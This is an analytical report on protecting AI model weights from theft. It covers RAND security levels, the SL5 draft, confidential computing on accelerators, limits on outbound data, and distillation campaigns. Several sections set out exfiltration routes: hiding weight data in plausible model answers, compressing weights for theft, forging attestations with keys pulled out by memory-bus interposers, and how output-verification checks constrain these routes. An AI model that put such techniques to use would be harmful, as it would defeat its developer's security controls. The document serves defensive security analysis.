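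The scores are expert opinions. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed most about the highest levels, where the danger is greatest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. There is little public evidence to settle this. RAND describes the levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

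A laboratory can open the cover of an HSM and check whether it erases its keys, but it can't run a comparable test of whether a company would withstand a foreign intelligence agency. It could check whether the company has taken the measures on RAND's list, but a company might take all of them and still have a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server.

The two schemes partly overlap. RAND's SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP's strictest requirements, and FedRAMP requires cryptography certified under FIPS 140. A company at SL4 would therefore own many FIPS 140 modules, each covering a small part of what the company has to protect.

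AI companies have begun to use RAND's scale in their own policies. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection at a level "generally aligned" with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are. According to ailabwatch, a newsletter critical of the companies' safety plans, the SL4 threshold is roughly the point where people are largely no longer involved in AI research. The newsletter also complains that the framework lacks the details to make the security plans credible.

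### The SL5 standard and NIST's draft

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with the technology of the time. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to make it achievable, with advice from security staff at AI companies and former government officials. In March 2026 it published a first draft of requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare.

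The draft calls for a network with no outside connections. The weights of the most dangerous models stay inside it in "Weight Enclaves", each of which occupies a single building and runs only approved, signed code. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so copying the weights out would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt. Larger transfers must be made on encrypted disks.

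Each link between sites in the wider network must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, each certified at FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether Level 3 is enough against such an attacker, or whether companies need encryptors with the NSA's Type 1 certification. Type 1 is a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors can get the equipment.

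Level 3 may well not be enough on its own. The nShield 5s got its certificate without a grade for side channels, and a state with $1 billion could afford to look for firmware flaws that the laboratory missed. But the encryptors would be in guarded rooms, where an attacker would struggle to get measuring equipment near them. Using two suppliers also helps, unless both bought the same chip software.

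The encryptors are also the easier part. The weights are readable inside the AI chips while the model runs. The draft requires tamper protection for those chips but leaves the choice of mechanisms to a risk assessment. It lets a company's own security chief or site manager certify the buildings, but leaves open whether such self-certification means much. DigiNotar's case is a reason for caution, since even an outside auditor had passed its badly designed network.

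NIST is drafting a less ambitious document for AI data centres, SP 800-239. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, summarises the draft. The draft covers access, computing, storage and management, and its recommendations include confidential computing and human approval before a model goes into production. It leaves buildings, staff and the supply chain to a related project, so on its own it would not address a bribed technician, whom RAND's SL3 is meant to stop.

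NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026 and describes it as groundwork for later guidelines. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but voluntary NIST documents tend to become compulsory, as the alert points out. Government contractors already have to follow NIST's general catalogue of security measures, which the SL5 draft builds on.

### The reported standing of OpenAI and Anthropic

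On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

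Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is serious because many of RAND's measures are invisible from outside. An outsider can't easily tell how many employees can copy the weights or whether anyone reads the access logs. The reviewers may have missed protections or weaknesses that only an insider would know about.

Anthropic's own account is not much more reassuring, however. In a risk report in August, the company described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said no other leading developer could stop them either. A company can meet SL3 without stopping such states, but RAND also expects it to stop insiders. Unless Anthropic means only unusually skilled insiders, its description supports a rating slightly below SL3.

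Reaching a higher level would slow the companies down. In Rosen's view, they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

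### What a testable grade for weights would need

The dispute over the ratings would be easier to settle if the reviewers had been given internal access. A FIPS laboratory gets the module, its design documents and its source code. An AI company has reason to be wary of giving outsiders that much access, since a detailed report on its defences would be worth stealing. It could let reviewers work on its premises and publish only the grade and the list of areas examined, including any marked "N/A".

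The reviewers would also need to set a boundary around the system they are grading. An HSM's boundary is its case, but the machines and people with access to a model's weights may be spread over several companies and countries. The SL5 draft's enclaves would help, because each is in one building and has few connections. A grade for an enclave would still mean little unless the reviewers also looked for copies elsewhere. Reviewers can miss a weakness outside the boundary, as they did with the USB drives, which passed because nobody had to examine the program that unlocked them.

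Some of the protections can be measured. Reviewers could test an enclave's limit on outbound data by trying to exceed it. At one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about three months to send. The SL5 draft does not yet set a figure for the limit, which would depend on the size of the model and how much data the company has to send out for legitimate work. Reviewers could also hide a harmless file of the same size among the weights and pay a skilled team to steal it. A failed attempt would show only that this team did not succeed with the time and money it had, so the certificate should state both.

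Grades for weights would have to cope with much faster change than FIPS 140 does. A company may make daily updates to the software that runs its models, and waiting a year for approval of each one would be impractical. It would make more sense to certify the parts that rarely change, such as the device that limits outgoing data and the store for decryption keys, and to inspect the rest repeatedly at short notice.

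Companies would still need a reason to have their security tested and graded. Vendors accepted FIPS 140 testing so they could sell to the federal government. The US government could similarly make a tested security grade a condition of buying AI services, although a developer that expected to earn more by moving quickly might forgo the contracts. A later RAND study examined how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, as possible models for AI.

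## Why weights cannot be guarded like a rarely used key

An AI developer looking for the safest way to keep a digital secret might want to copy IANA, which takes the DNS root key out of its safe only four times a year. That would not work for a model with paying customers. The reasons form an argument with five premises:

1. A root key is safest because its owner almost never uses it.
2. Weights earn their value only in use, and the machines read them for every text token they produce.
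3. The computation needs many accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, so the weights sit in many machines.
4. Researchers must be able to inspect the weights and change them.
5. A signature reveals nothing practical about its key, whereas a model's answers can teach another model to imitate it.

The weights of a model in service cannot be guarded like a rarely used key. But some of the reasons given for this are also true of keys that companies keep in isolated hardware, so those reasons cannot explain why weights are different.

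### Constant use

An owner who seldom needs a key can keep it disconnected, but rare use alone does not protect it. Bit9 had not used its old signing key for about six months when intruders stole it from a virtual machine. DigiNotar's CCV key seems to have escaped misuse because its smartcard was in a vault.

A developer can't disconnect weights that customers are using. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that a model processes the whole prompt at once but then writes its answer one text token at a time. For each new text token, the accelerators must reread the weights from memory. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes. To write an answer of 500 text tokens, the hardware reads those 140 gigabytes 500 times, or 70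 terabytes in total.

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token of text. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyses a DeepSeek-style model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of weights called experts, and the model picks eight of them per layer for each token. This does not let a developer keep the idle weights somewhere safer, because a server works on many answers at once and they need different experts. If it is writing 64 answers and each picks its experts at random, the chance that a particular expert is idle at a given step is (248/256)^64, or about 13%. On average, then, about 87% of the experts are in use at each step, and the set changes from one step to the next.

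Constant use doesn't rule out strong isolation, however. Cloud companies sign access tokens around the clock, and Microsoft now keeps its token-signing keys in HSMs. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* says a company can also keep the key that signs its software updates in hardware-protected memory. These keys are easier to isolate than weights, so frequency of use alone doesn't explain why weights are hard to isolate.

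### The size of the computation

Weights differ from keys in how much work the protected device has to do. A common type of elliptic-curve signing key is 32 bytes, while a trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte. Storing a terabyte is easy, but the device also has to compute with it.

An HSM does little computation to sign a program, because it receives only a short hash, however large the program is. But a language model uses weights in every layer, so the protected device would have to do nearly all the model's arithmetic. For the DeepSeek-style model, that means a multiplication and an addition for each of 37 billion weights, or about 74 billion operations per text token.

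The weights also have to be decrypted wherever the computation runs, even if the company encrypts them everywhere else. elsiejang1 points out that the operating system, the software that divides one machine among several customers, and the cloud company's administrative tools can normally all read a server's working memory.

The largest models do not fit in the memory of a single accelerator. Before large language models, data centres usually ran a trained model on one chip, according to Ma and Patterson. The DeepSeek-style model runs on 16 accelerators in two machines, with about 42 gigabytes of weights on each accelerator. The accelerators also need memory for each user's conversation. *BOOST* (2026) puts this at a gigabyte for a long conversation with DeepSeek's R1 model. A protective boundary around one working copy would therefore have to enclose both machines and the connection between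 them.

Engineers may be able to shrink this boundary by storing each weight less precisely or by using denser memory. The largest model in *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) has 753 billion parameters and takes up about 445 gigabytes, or 0.6 bytes per parameter. Ma and Patterson recommend research on a type of flash memory that would hold 512 gigabytes per stack of chips, versus 48 for the fast memory they compare it with. Two such stacks could hold a terabyte of weights. But they expect the extra room to make much bigger models affordable, in which case the boundary might not shrink. *Who Needs DRAM?* proposes the opposite approach, streaming the weights to the accelerators through optical fibre, and the boundary would then have to include the fibre.

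Even if a whole model fitted into one box, a developer with many customers would need many boxes. A company that runs the DeepSeek-style model on 10,000 accelerators in groups of 16 has 625 complete copies in memory. Isolation is still possible with many copies, since login keys are also in use on many machines, but it is more expensive, especially when the machines differ. elsiejang1 reports that by November 2025 Anthropic was using chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, each with its own security design.

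### Idle models and research access

A developer can guard retired models much as IANA guards its key. The isolated storage that RAND recommends at SL5, "except for production use", would also suit a finished model awaiting launch.

An unreleased model may still be in use. RAND lists five settings in which a company has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations run by other organisations. A developer whose programmers use an unreleased model all day has to keep its weights loaded, just as it would for customers. It can put the weights in cold storage only if it is willing to do without the model for a while.

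Research makes weights harder to guard than a signing key because AI researchers need to work on the trained model, for instance to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) or to examine the numbers that pass between its layers. Nobody needs to study or improve a signing key, since the owner of a weak key can make another.

But researchers can do much of this without being able to copy the file. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the public service without seeing the weights. RAND recommends copy-resistant software for staff from SL3 upwards. This can work because most uses don't require free access to the full weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access to perhaps a few dozen. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

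The interface can leak the weights through the commands it permits, a weakness HSM designers know well. Clulow extracted a key with two permitted commands, and researchers need many more commands than a certificate authority does. A tool that reports any number inside the model on request could reveal all the weights, a few at a time. Researchers also keep inventing experiments that the interface doesn't support, and someone has to check each new command before it runs next to the weights. A company can therefore separate its researchers from the file if it accepts slower research, but a company racing its competitors may not want to.

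### Extracting weights from a model's answers

With a well-designed signature method, an outsider can collect any number of signatures without getting closer to the key, but badly designed algorithms do leak their keys. RAND cites COMP128-1, the original algorithm for authenticating phones on GSM, the main 2G standard. An attacker could work out the secret key by running the algorithm many times. Engineers can replace a flawed algorithm like that, but a model's answers are informative even when everything works as intended, because customers pay for information.

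An attacker might try to calculate the weights from the model's answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this for one layer of several commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, but the internal list in a model of that period typically had only a few thousand numbers, so the scores could not all vary independently.

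In a toy model with two internal numbers and a vocabulary of three, the scores for three prompts might be (1, 2, 3), (4, 1, 5) and (5, 3, 8). The last score is always the sum of the other two. Someone who sees enough of these lists can conclude that the model has only two internal numbers, and can reconstruct the layer that turns them into scores. But they can't tell whether the internal numbers are the first two scores or some mixture of them. The real attack had the same limitation.

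Commercial services showed customers only the few highest scores. But some also let customers raise the scores of chosen text tokens, and the team worked out the hidden scores by raising different tokens in turn. It recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, it found the length of the internal list and estimated that recovering the last layer would cost less than $2,000.

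The last layer is a small part of a model. OpenAI and Google changed their services afterwards to block the attack or make it more expensive. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, still uses the 2024 result as its example of recovering parameters from a commercial language model. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed about whether extracting a full set of weights was very easy or obviously infeasible.

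By a rough estimate, recovering a model's exact weights from its text output alone seems infeasible. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. An attacker would need at least 480 billion tokens to determine a trillion one-byte weights exactly, even if every token carried that maximum, and tokens of ordinary prose carry far less.

### Distillation

An attacker who wants the model's abilities does not need its exact weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model to answer the same way. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of use.

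In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US companies' models on an industrial scale. The three US agencies say these Chinese companies have collected billions of text tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot AI allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

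According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests across the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is. They also used a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When a developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

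The advisory dates DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This inconsistency is a reason for caution about exactly which model learned from which. The claim that such campaigns took place is better supported, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported them in February 2026. Lawfare gives Anthropic's figures as 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass for busy customers. A limit on each account's use, which RAND recommends from SL3 upwards, would therefore do little against a campaign like this.

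The agencies want developers to look for suspicious patterns across accounts, share what they find with cloud companies and resellers, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected imitators. The last measure could backfire if a developer wrongly suspects an honest customer. The agencies say the Chinese companies already check the answers' quality to detect such countermeasures.

### How an imitation differs from a stolen copy

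A stolen copy gives the same answers as the original to every prompt, whereas an imitation resembles the original mainly on the kinds of prompt its makers asked about. In an April 2026 memo quoted by Defense One (2026), the White House said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the memo also says that such models can perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost. Both can be true because an imitator can concentrate on the skills that benchmarks measure.

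The imitator also has to do much more work than a thief. It needs its own model to train, the computing power to train it and people who know how to do it. When the developer of the original releases a better version, the imitator has to collect new answers. A thief needs only enough hardware to run the stolen file, and has the model's full abilities from the first day.

An imitator who distils a model can learn only from its answers. If the developer's filters block questions about making biological weapons, the imitator will get few useful answers, while a thief can run the model without the filters. Outsiders can't distil a model that only the developer's staff can use, but a thief who reaches the servers can steal it. Distillation therefore threatens a developer's commercial lead more than it threatens the secrecy of a model's most dangerous abilities.

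### Which premises survive

Model weights are harder to guard than a rarely used key mainly because running the model takes so much computation. This is also why constant use matters. An HSM can sign all day with a 32-byte key, but a developer that serves a large model has to protect whole groups of accelerators all day. The weights are spread over many machines partly because of the size of the computation and partly because of the number of customers, so better memory would reduce the spread but not end it. The need for research access is a weaker reason, because a company can restrict that access, although doing so slows research.

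Models differ from keys in that another model can learn from their answers, which is called distillation. Distillation would work just as well if the weights were perfectly secured, because the model still has to give users answers, so it doesn't explain why weights are hard to lock up. It limits how much of a model's commercial value a developer can protect by guarding the weights, but it is no reason to guard them less carefully.

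## Whether non-exportable hardware can be extended to model weights

An HSM for model weights would take in prompts, return answers and have no command for releasing the weights. Engineers have tried to approximate this in four ways. A developer can release the decryption key only to machines that run approved software, shield the accelerators while they compute, limit the data centre's outbound traffic so that a file as large as the weights cannot leave, or run the model on weights that stay encrypted throughout. Selective key release achieves little without shielded accelerators, and limits on outbound traffic can back up both.

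### Releasing the key only to approved software

An ordinary HSM will decrypt the weights for any server that logs in correctly, including one that an intruder has taken over. Attestation makes this access harder to abuse by letting the developer's key service check what software a machine is running before sending it the decryption key. A processor that supports attestation hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.

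*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, explains how to build a model service on this principle. It is a reference design for others to adapt, not a description of how Anthropic runs Claude.

The developer encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in cloud storage, while the key stays in the key service. When a server starts, a loader program launches the model software in a protected area of memory that the server's operating system cannot read. The model software generates a new key pair, and the processor signs a document containing the public key and a hash of the software. The key service checks the signature, confirms that the hash is on its approved list, encrypts the weights' key with the public key and sends it back. The loader passes this message to the model software but can't read it, because only the model software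 has the private key. The model software uses the private key to recover the weights' key, then decrypts the weights.

A customer's prompt takes a similar route. The customer's program asks for a signed document of the same kind, checks it, and encrypts the prompt so that only software in the protected area can decrypt it. The server's outer programs forward the prompt through a single tunnel. The protected software decrypts the prompt, runs the model, and sends an encrypted answer back through the tunnel. In a simpler variant, the cloud company decrypts the prompt before forwarding it, which still protects the weights but not the customer's privacy.

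DigiNotar's intruder had administrator rights on the CA servers and could misuse the keys but not copy them. This design aims to protect weights in the same way. An intruder with administrator rights on the server could send prompts, but could not read the protected memory or get the key by running their own program.

The approved list then becomes the obvious target. If the key service belongs to the developer's cloud account, an intruder who takes over an administrator's login can edit the list and decrypt the weights. The developer can run its own key service elsewhere, but then has to write the attestation checks itself, and write them correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that for SL4 and SL5 the key must stay inside the protected area, which is awkward on some current systems because the area has no permanent storage.

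Old entries on the list are dangerous too. If the developer fixes a flaw in the model software but leaves the old version's hash on the list, an intruder can start the old version, exploit the flaw and read the weights. For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. This is practical even for a busy model, because the server needs the key only when it loads the weights, not for each prompt.

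A matching hash proves which program is running, but not that it is safe, since an intruder on the build server may have tampered with it. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which several parties separately compile the same source code and compare the results.

The key exchange adds no noticeable overhead to each answer, but loading the model can be slow. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) took 287 seconds to load an open model with about 120 billion parameters into a shielded accelerator with the standard loader, and 8.4 seconds with a loader they wrote for the purpose. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial service that runs models in protected machines and uses Intel's attestation service to verify them.

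### Shielding the accelerators

Accelerators do most of a model's arithmetic, so a protected area on the main processor alone would leave the weights exposed where they are used most. In July 2023, NVIDIA's H100 became the first GPU to ship with built-in confidential computing. The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts traffic between accelerators working on the same model.

On a Blackwell server, the hardware encrypts the protected area of main memory, the link from the processor to the accelerators, and the links among the accelerators. Each accelerator's own memory holds the weights unencrypted, and the hardware protects them by blocking outside access. Yin and Wang give this as the reason that the accelerator's own work barely slows down.

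The developer has to trust the chips and firmware made by NVIDIA and the processor's maker, along with all the software in the protected area. When several customers share a large server, the developer must also trust the cloud company's program that controls the switches between accelerators. Yin and Wang found that customers cannot yet use attestation to check which version of that program is running or how it has set the switches.

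The slowdown from confidential computing depends mostly on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same server with the protection on and off. The protection reduced output by 1 to 3% with well-configured software and by 30 to 40% with some standard settings. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13 to 27% on a newer Blackwell GPU.

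Both pairs of researchers attribute the slowdown to communication. The accelerators calculate at practically full speed, but every message between the processor and an accelerator takes longer. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, sending one task to an accelerator took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. When they simulated generating one text token, for which the processor sends about 181 tasks, the work took 2.4 times as long with protection. It took only 4% longer when they bundled all the tasks in advance. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of one performance loss by changing a single setting.

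Both pairs of researchers work for companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, and many of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. But they explain what causes the loss and show that fixing it eliminates most of the loss, which makes the low figures believable. Neither pair tested whether the protection keeps attackers out.

Only some chips have the feature. elsiejang1 found no public documentation of an equivalent on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or AMD's Instinct accelerators. Some of these can rely on a protected area in the main processor instead, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight". A developer that serves one model on several companies' chips can use the full design only for the copies on chips that have the feature.

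### Physical attacks on the shield

In 2025, university researchers published three attacks that bypass confidential computing with a small circuit placed between a server's processor and its memory. Two of them are WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and Birmingham. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment at $50 to $1,000. KU Leuven said its device cost less than 50 euros and needed only limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

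Both attacks worked on an older type of memory. In October, the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers extended WireTap to the type used in current servers, in an attack they called TEE.fail. These systems encrypt the memory, but the same data in the same place always encrypts to the same value, so someone who watches the memory traffic can work out some of the contents.

TEE.fail matters most for key release. The researchers extracted the keys that processors use to sign attestations, on machines with current security updates. They could then pass off an unprotected computer as a protected one, even in NVIDIA's checks. A key service that relied on a forged attestation would send the attacker the key to the weights. Extracting the key from a single eSIM chip had a similar effect.

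If a key service accepts any genuine processor, an attacker can buy one and tamper with it at home, where the developer's data centre guards can't stop them. The developer can reduce this risk by accepting only individual processors it knows are in guarded buildings. It should also guard the encrypted weights, since the key is useless without them.

The manufacturers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for not planning a fix. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also excludes physical attacks and side channels from what its system protects against. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can repair the flaw they found.

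This position is reasonable if the aim is to keep a cloud company's remote administrators out of customers' data. But it means such a server can't be treated as an HSM, since a good HSM erases its keys when someone opens it. According to elsiejang1, SL4 requires confidential computing with protection against physical attack, so current accelerators would fall short even if a developer configured them perfectly.

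Work published in 2026 has not closed this gap. *PAL\*M* (2026), a research design for attesting facts about AI models, still assumes that nobody taps the memory or swaps the accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection and an accelerator that controls access to its own memory, which Blackwell leaves to the main processor. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists hardening AI chips against side channels as neglected research that governments should fund.

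Thiergart and colleagues also point out that an intruder on the server might combine approved operations into a sequence that outputs the weights, much as Clulow combined HSM commands to extract a key. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations arrive in an approved order. Alternatively, the developer could allow only large, pre-checked blocks of operations. This would give an intruder fewer operations to combine but make the software harder to write.

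### A sealed cluster with a narrow exit

A model's weights are much larger than any answer it gives, so a developer can try to limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights while still letting answers through. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had begun to impose such limits. It expects them to become low enough that a thief would find it very hard to copy out a whole model before anyone noticed.

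The SL5 draft would build such a limit into the hardware. Working within a low limit is harder than paying for the equipment, which need not be expensive. nacicankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices to monitor all traffic between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the site.

A terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. But a service that writes a million text tokens per second, at four bytes each, sends out 32 megabits per second, which is enough to carry a terabyte in about three days. If the developer sets the limit on outgoing data high enough for its ordinary traffic, the limit alone will not stop a thief who has a week.

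A thief who controls the server can't replace customers' answers with pieces of the weights, because customers would complain, but can hide the data in plausible answers to the thief's own accounts. Where the model could equally well write "big" or "large", the choice can stand for a 0 or a 1. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) calculates how long the theft would take by dividing the size of the weights by the amount of hidden data the thief can receive each day. If the thief's accounts get 1% of the service's output and a tenth of that carries hidden data, they receive about 350 megabytes a day, and a terabyte takes nearly eight years. A state that could also intercept and read everyone else's answers would need about a month.

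Compression would help a thief by reducing the amount of data to copy. Developers already compress models, but a thief could compress them further, because the result doesn't have to run fast and any damage can be repaired later with more training. Brown and colleagues shrank a model of 1.5 billion parameters 16-fold, to about one bit per weight, and after repair its accuracy on a general knowledge test was 1.6% lower. They suggest that 100-fold compression or more may be possible for larger models, but this is less certain because the estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on how well a repaired model worked. The saving is also smaller if the developer already stores its weights compactly. For example, going from one byte per weight to one bit is an eightfold reduction.

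The developer can reduce the hidden data by checking answers before they leave. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use a separate, trusted server to rerun the model on the same prompt. The model's random choices come from a formula with a known starting number, so the server can reuse that number and should get almost the same answer. Rounding causes small differences, but a thief who picks words to carry a message causes larger ones. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the check reduced the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the output, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower.

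| Route out for a terabyte of weights | Uncompressed | Compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Link of 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| All the text of the example service | 2.9 days | 4.3 hours |
| Link of 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days |
| Data hidden in all that text, despite output checking | 580 days | 36 days |

If a thief compresses the weights, a limit of 1 megabit per second protects them for days instead of months. With output checking, the developer has more than a month to discover the theft even in the worst case in the table, and a thief who received only 1% of the answers would need about ten years.

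The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, so the developer has to protect that machine at least as well as the one it checks. According to Rinberg and colleagues, a model can process existing text three to ten times as fast as it writes new text, so rechecking every answer might add between a tenth and a third to the computing bill. The check would not stop a model whose normal behaviour was to reveal its weights, because the trusted server would produce the same answer.

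The developer could also compress the legitimate answers and use a slower link out of the sealed cluster. A small model outside the cluster would expand the answers for the customer. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, report that language models can compress text to about a tenth of its size without changing a word, and to about 3% if a model first rewrites the answer more briefly. At 3%, the example service could run over a link of about 1 megabit per second.

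In another experiment, a small model asked ten yes-or-no questions about a problem, and only a large model's ten answers left the cluster. Depending on the test, the small model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed and the large model could solve. But when the small model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on several tests and better on one set of competition mathematics problems. Much of the gain therefore came from giving the small model a second attempt, and this method is a long way from replacing full answers.

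Limiting how much data can leave the cluster is much harder when a model produces speech or video. Ten pages of text take up about 30 kilobytes, while half an hour of speech takes up several megabytes even at telephone quality. A developer could restrict its most valuable model to text and use a less valuable model in another cluster to convert its answers to speech.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the cluster. They suggest saving capacity by removing the model's working notes from its answers, or by summarising results inside the cluster. Their sealed network has no outside connection, so it could not host a public chatbot. A developer could use the same narrow exit for a public service, but that would require a permanent outside connection, which the SL5 draft forbids.

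### Computing on encrypted weights

With homomorphic encryption, a computer can calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy RSA key with the public numbers 33 and 3 illustrates this. Encrypting 2 means raising it to the power 3, which gives 8. Encrypting 4 the same way gives 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 after dividing by 33. Anyone can multiply 8 by 31 and take the remainder, 17, without knowing the original numbers or the decrypted result. The owner decrypts 17 with the secret power 7 and gets 8, which is 2 times 4.

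RSA allows only multiplication on encrypted numbers, but running a language model also requires addition. Other encryption methods allow both, so a server could use them to run a model without ever holding readable weights. A thief who copied the server's memory would get only encrypted numbers, and the developer would not need to trust the chip makers or keep intruders away from the machine.

The slowdown is prohibitive. Estimates commonly range from a thousandfold to a millionfold, depending on the method and the calculation. Even at a thousandfold, a service that normally writes 50 tokens per second would take 20 seconds per token, or nearly three hours for a 500-token answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that such methods were not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI services need.

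Even with a faster method, the model's answers would come out encrypted, so some device would have to hold the secret key and decrypt them. An intruder could send that device a piece of the encrypted weights disguised as an answer. To prevent this, the device would need proof that each item was the result of running the model. Cryptographers can produce such proofs, but for models the size of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, the 2025 paper by Rinberg and colleagues puts the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per text token. Computing on encrypted weights is still at the research stage, while developers can already buy confidential computing and install exit limits.

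### What optimists and sceptics can claim

Optimists can point out that demand for privacy can help fund weight security, because many customers want to use AI without letting the cloud company read their prompts, and a machine that protects prompts can also protect weights. perfectforward's *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says that a thief would have to break the same protections to steal the weights as to read users' queries. Such a system can run as little as 1% slower than an unprotected one. A limit on data leaving the cluster also doesn't depend on the chip makers. If a flaw in NVIDIA's firmware exposed the weights inside the cluster, a thief would still have to get them past that limit.

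The sceptics' best argument is that developers run many of their models in other companies' data centres, whose staff can open the servers. The hardware makers say openly that their products don't protect against this. The protected area is also far more complicated than an HSM. It contains an operating system, drivers and serving software that changes often, while researchers have found serious flaws even in devices that do little more than sign and encrypt. Finally, a model that becomes ten times as popular has to send out ten times as much text, in which a thief can hide ten times as much data.

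The two sides disagree partly because they have different thieves in mind. The optimists have the better case about a remote intruder with stolen administrator passwords, as at RSA and DigiNotar, because the design prevents administrators from reading the weights. The sceptics are right about a state that can recruit a technician at the data centre. Exit limits would still slow the theft if the technician only attached a device to the server, but not if the technician could carry out a disk with readable weights on it.

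### Training and research

All this is easiest for a finished model that answers prompts. The software that serves it does one job, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a well-designed version can load many different models and might rarely need changing. Their design does not cover training, fine-tuning or research into a model's inner workings.

During training, the accelerators constantly exchange weight updates, and the hardware has to encrypt each exchange. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10 to 13% on eight accelerators in one server. They did not test training across many servers, which a frontier model needs. A 10% slowdown on a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is also much more expensive than a 1% slowdown on a chatbot.

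Engineers also lose some of the tools they use to find out why a training run is slow or failing. The protection disables the programs that record what an accelerator is doing and makes its internal clock less precise, because both could leak secrets.

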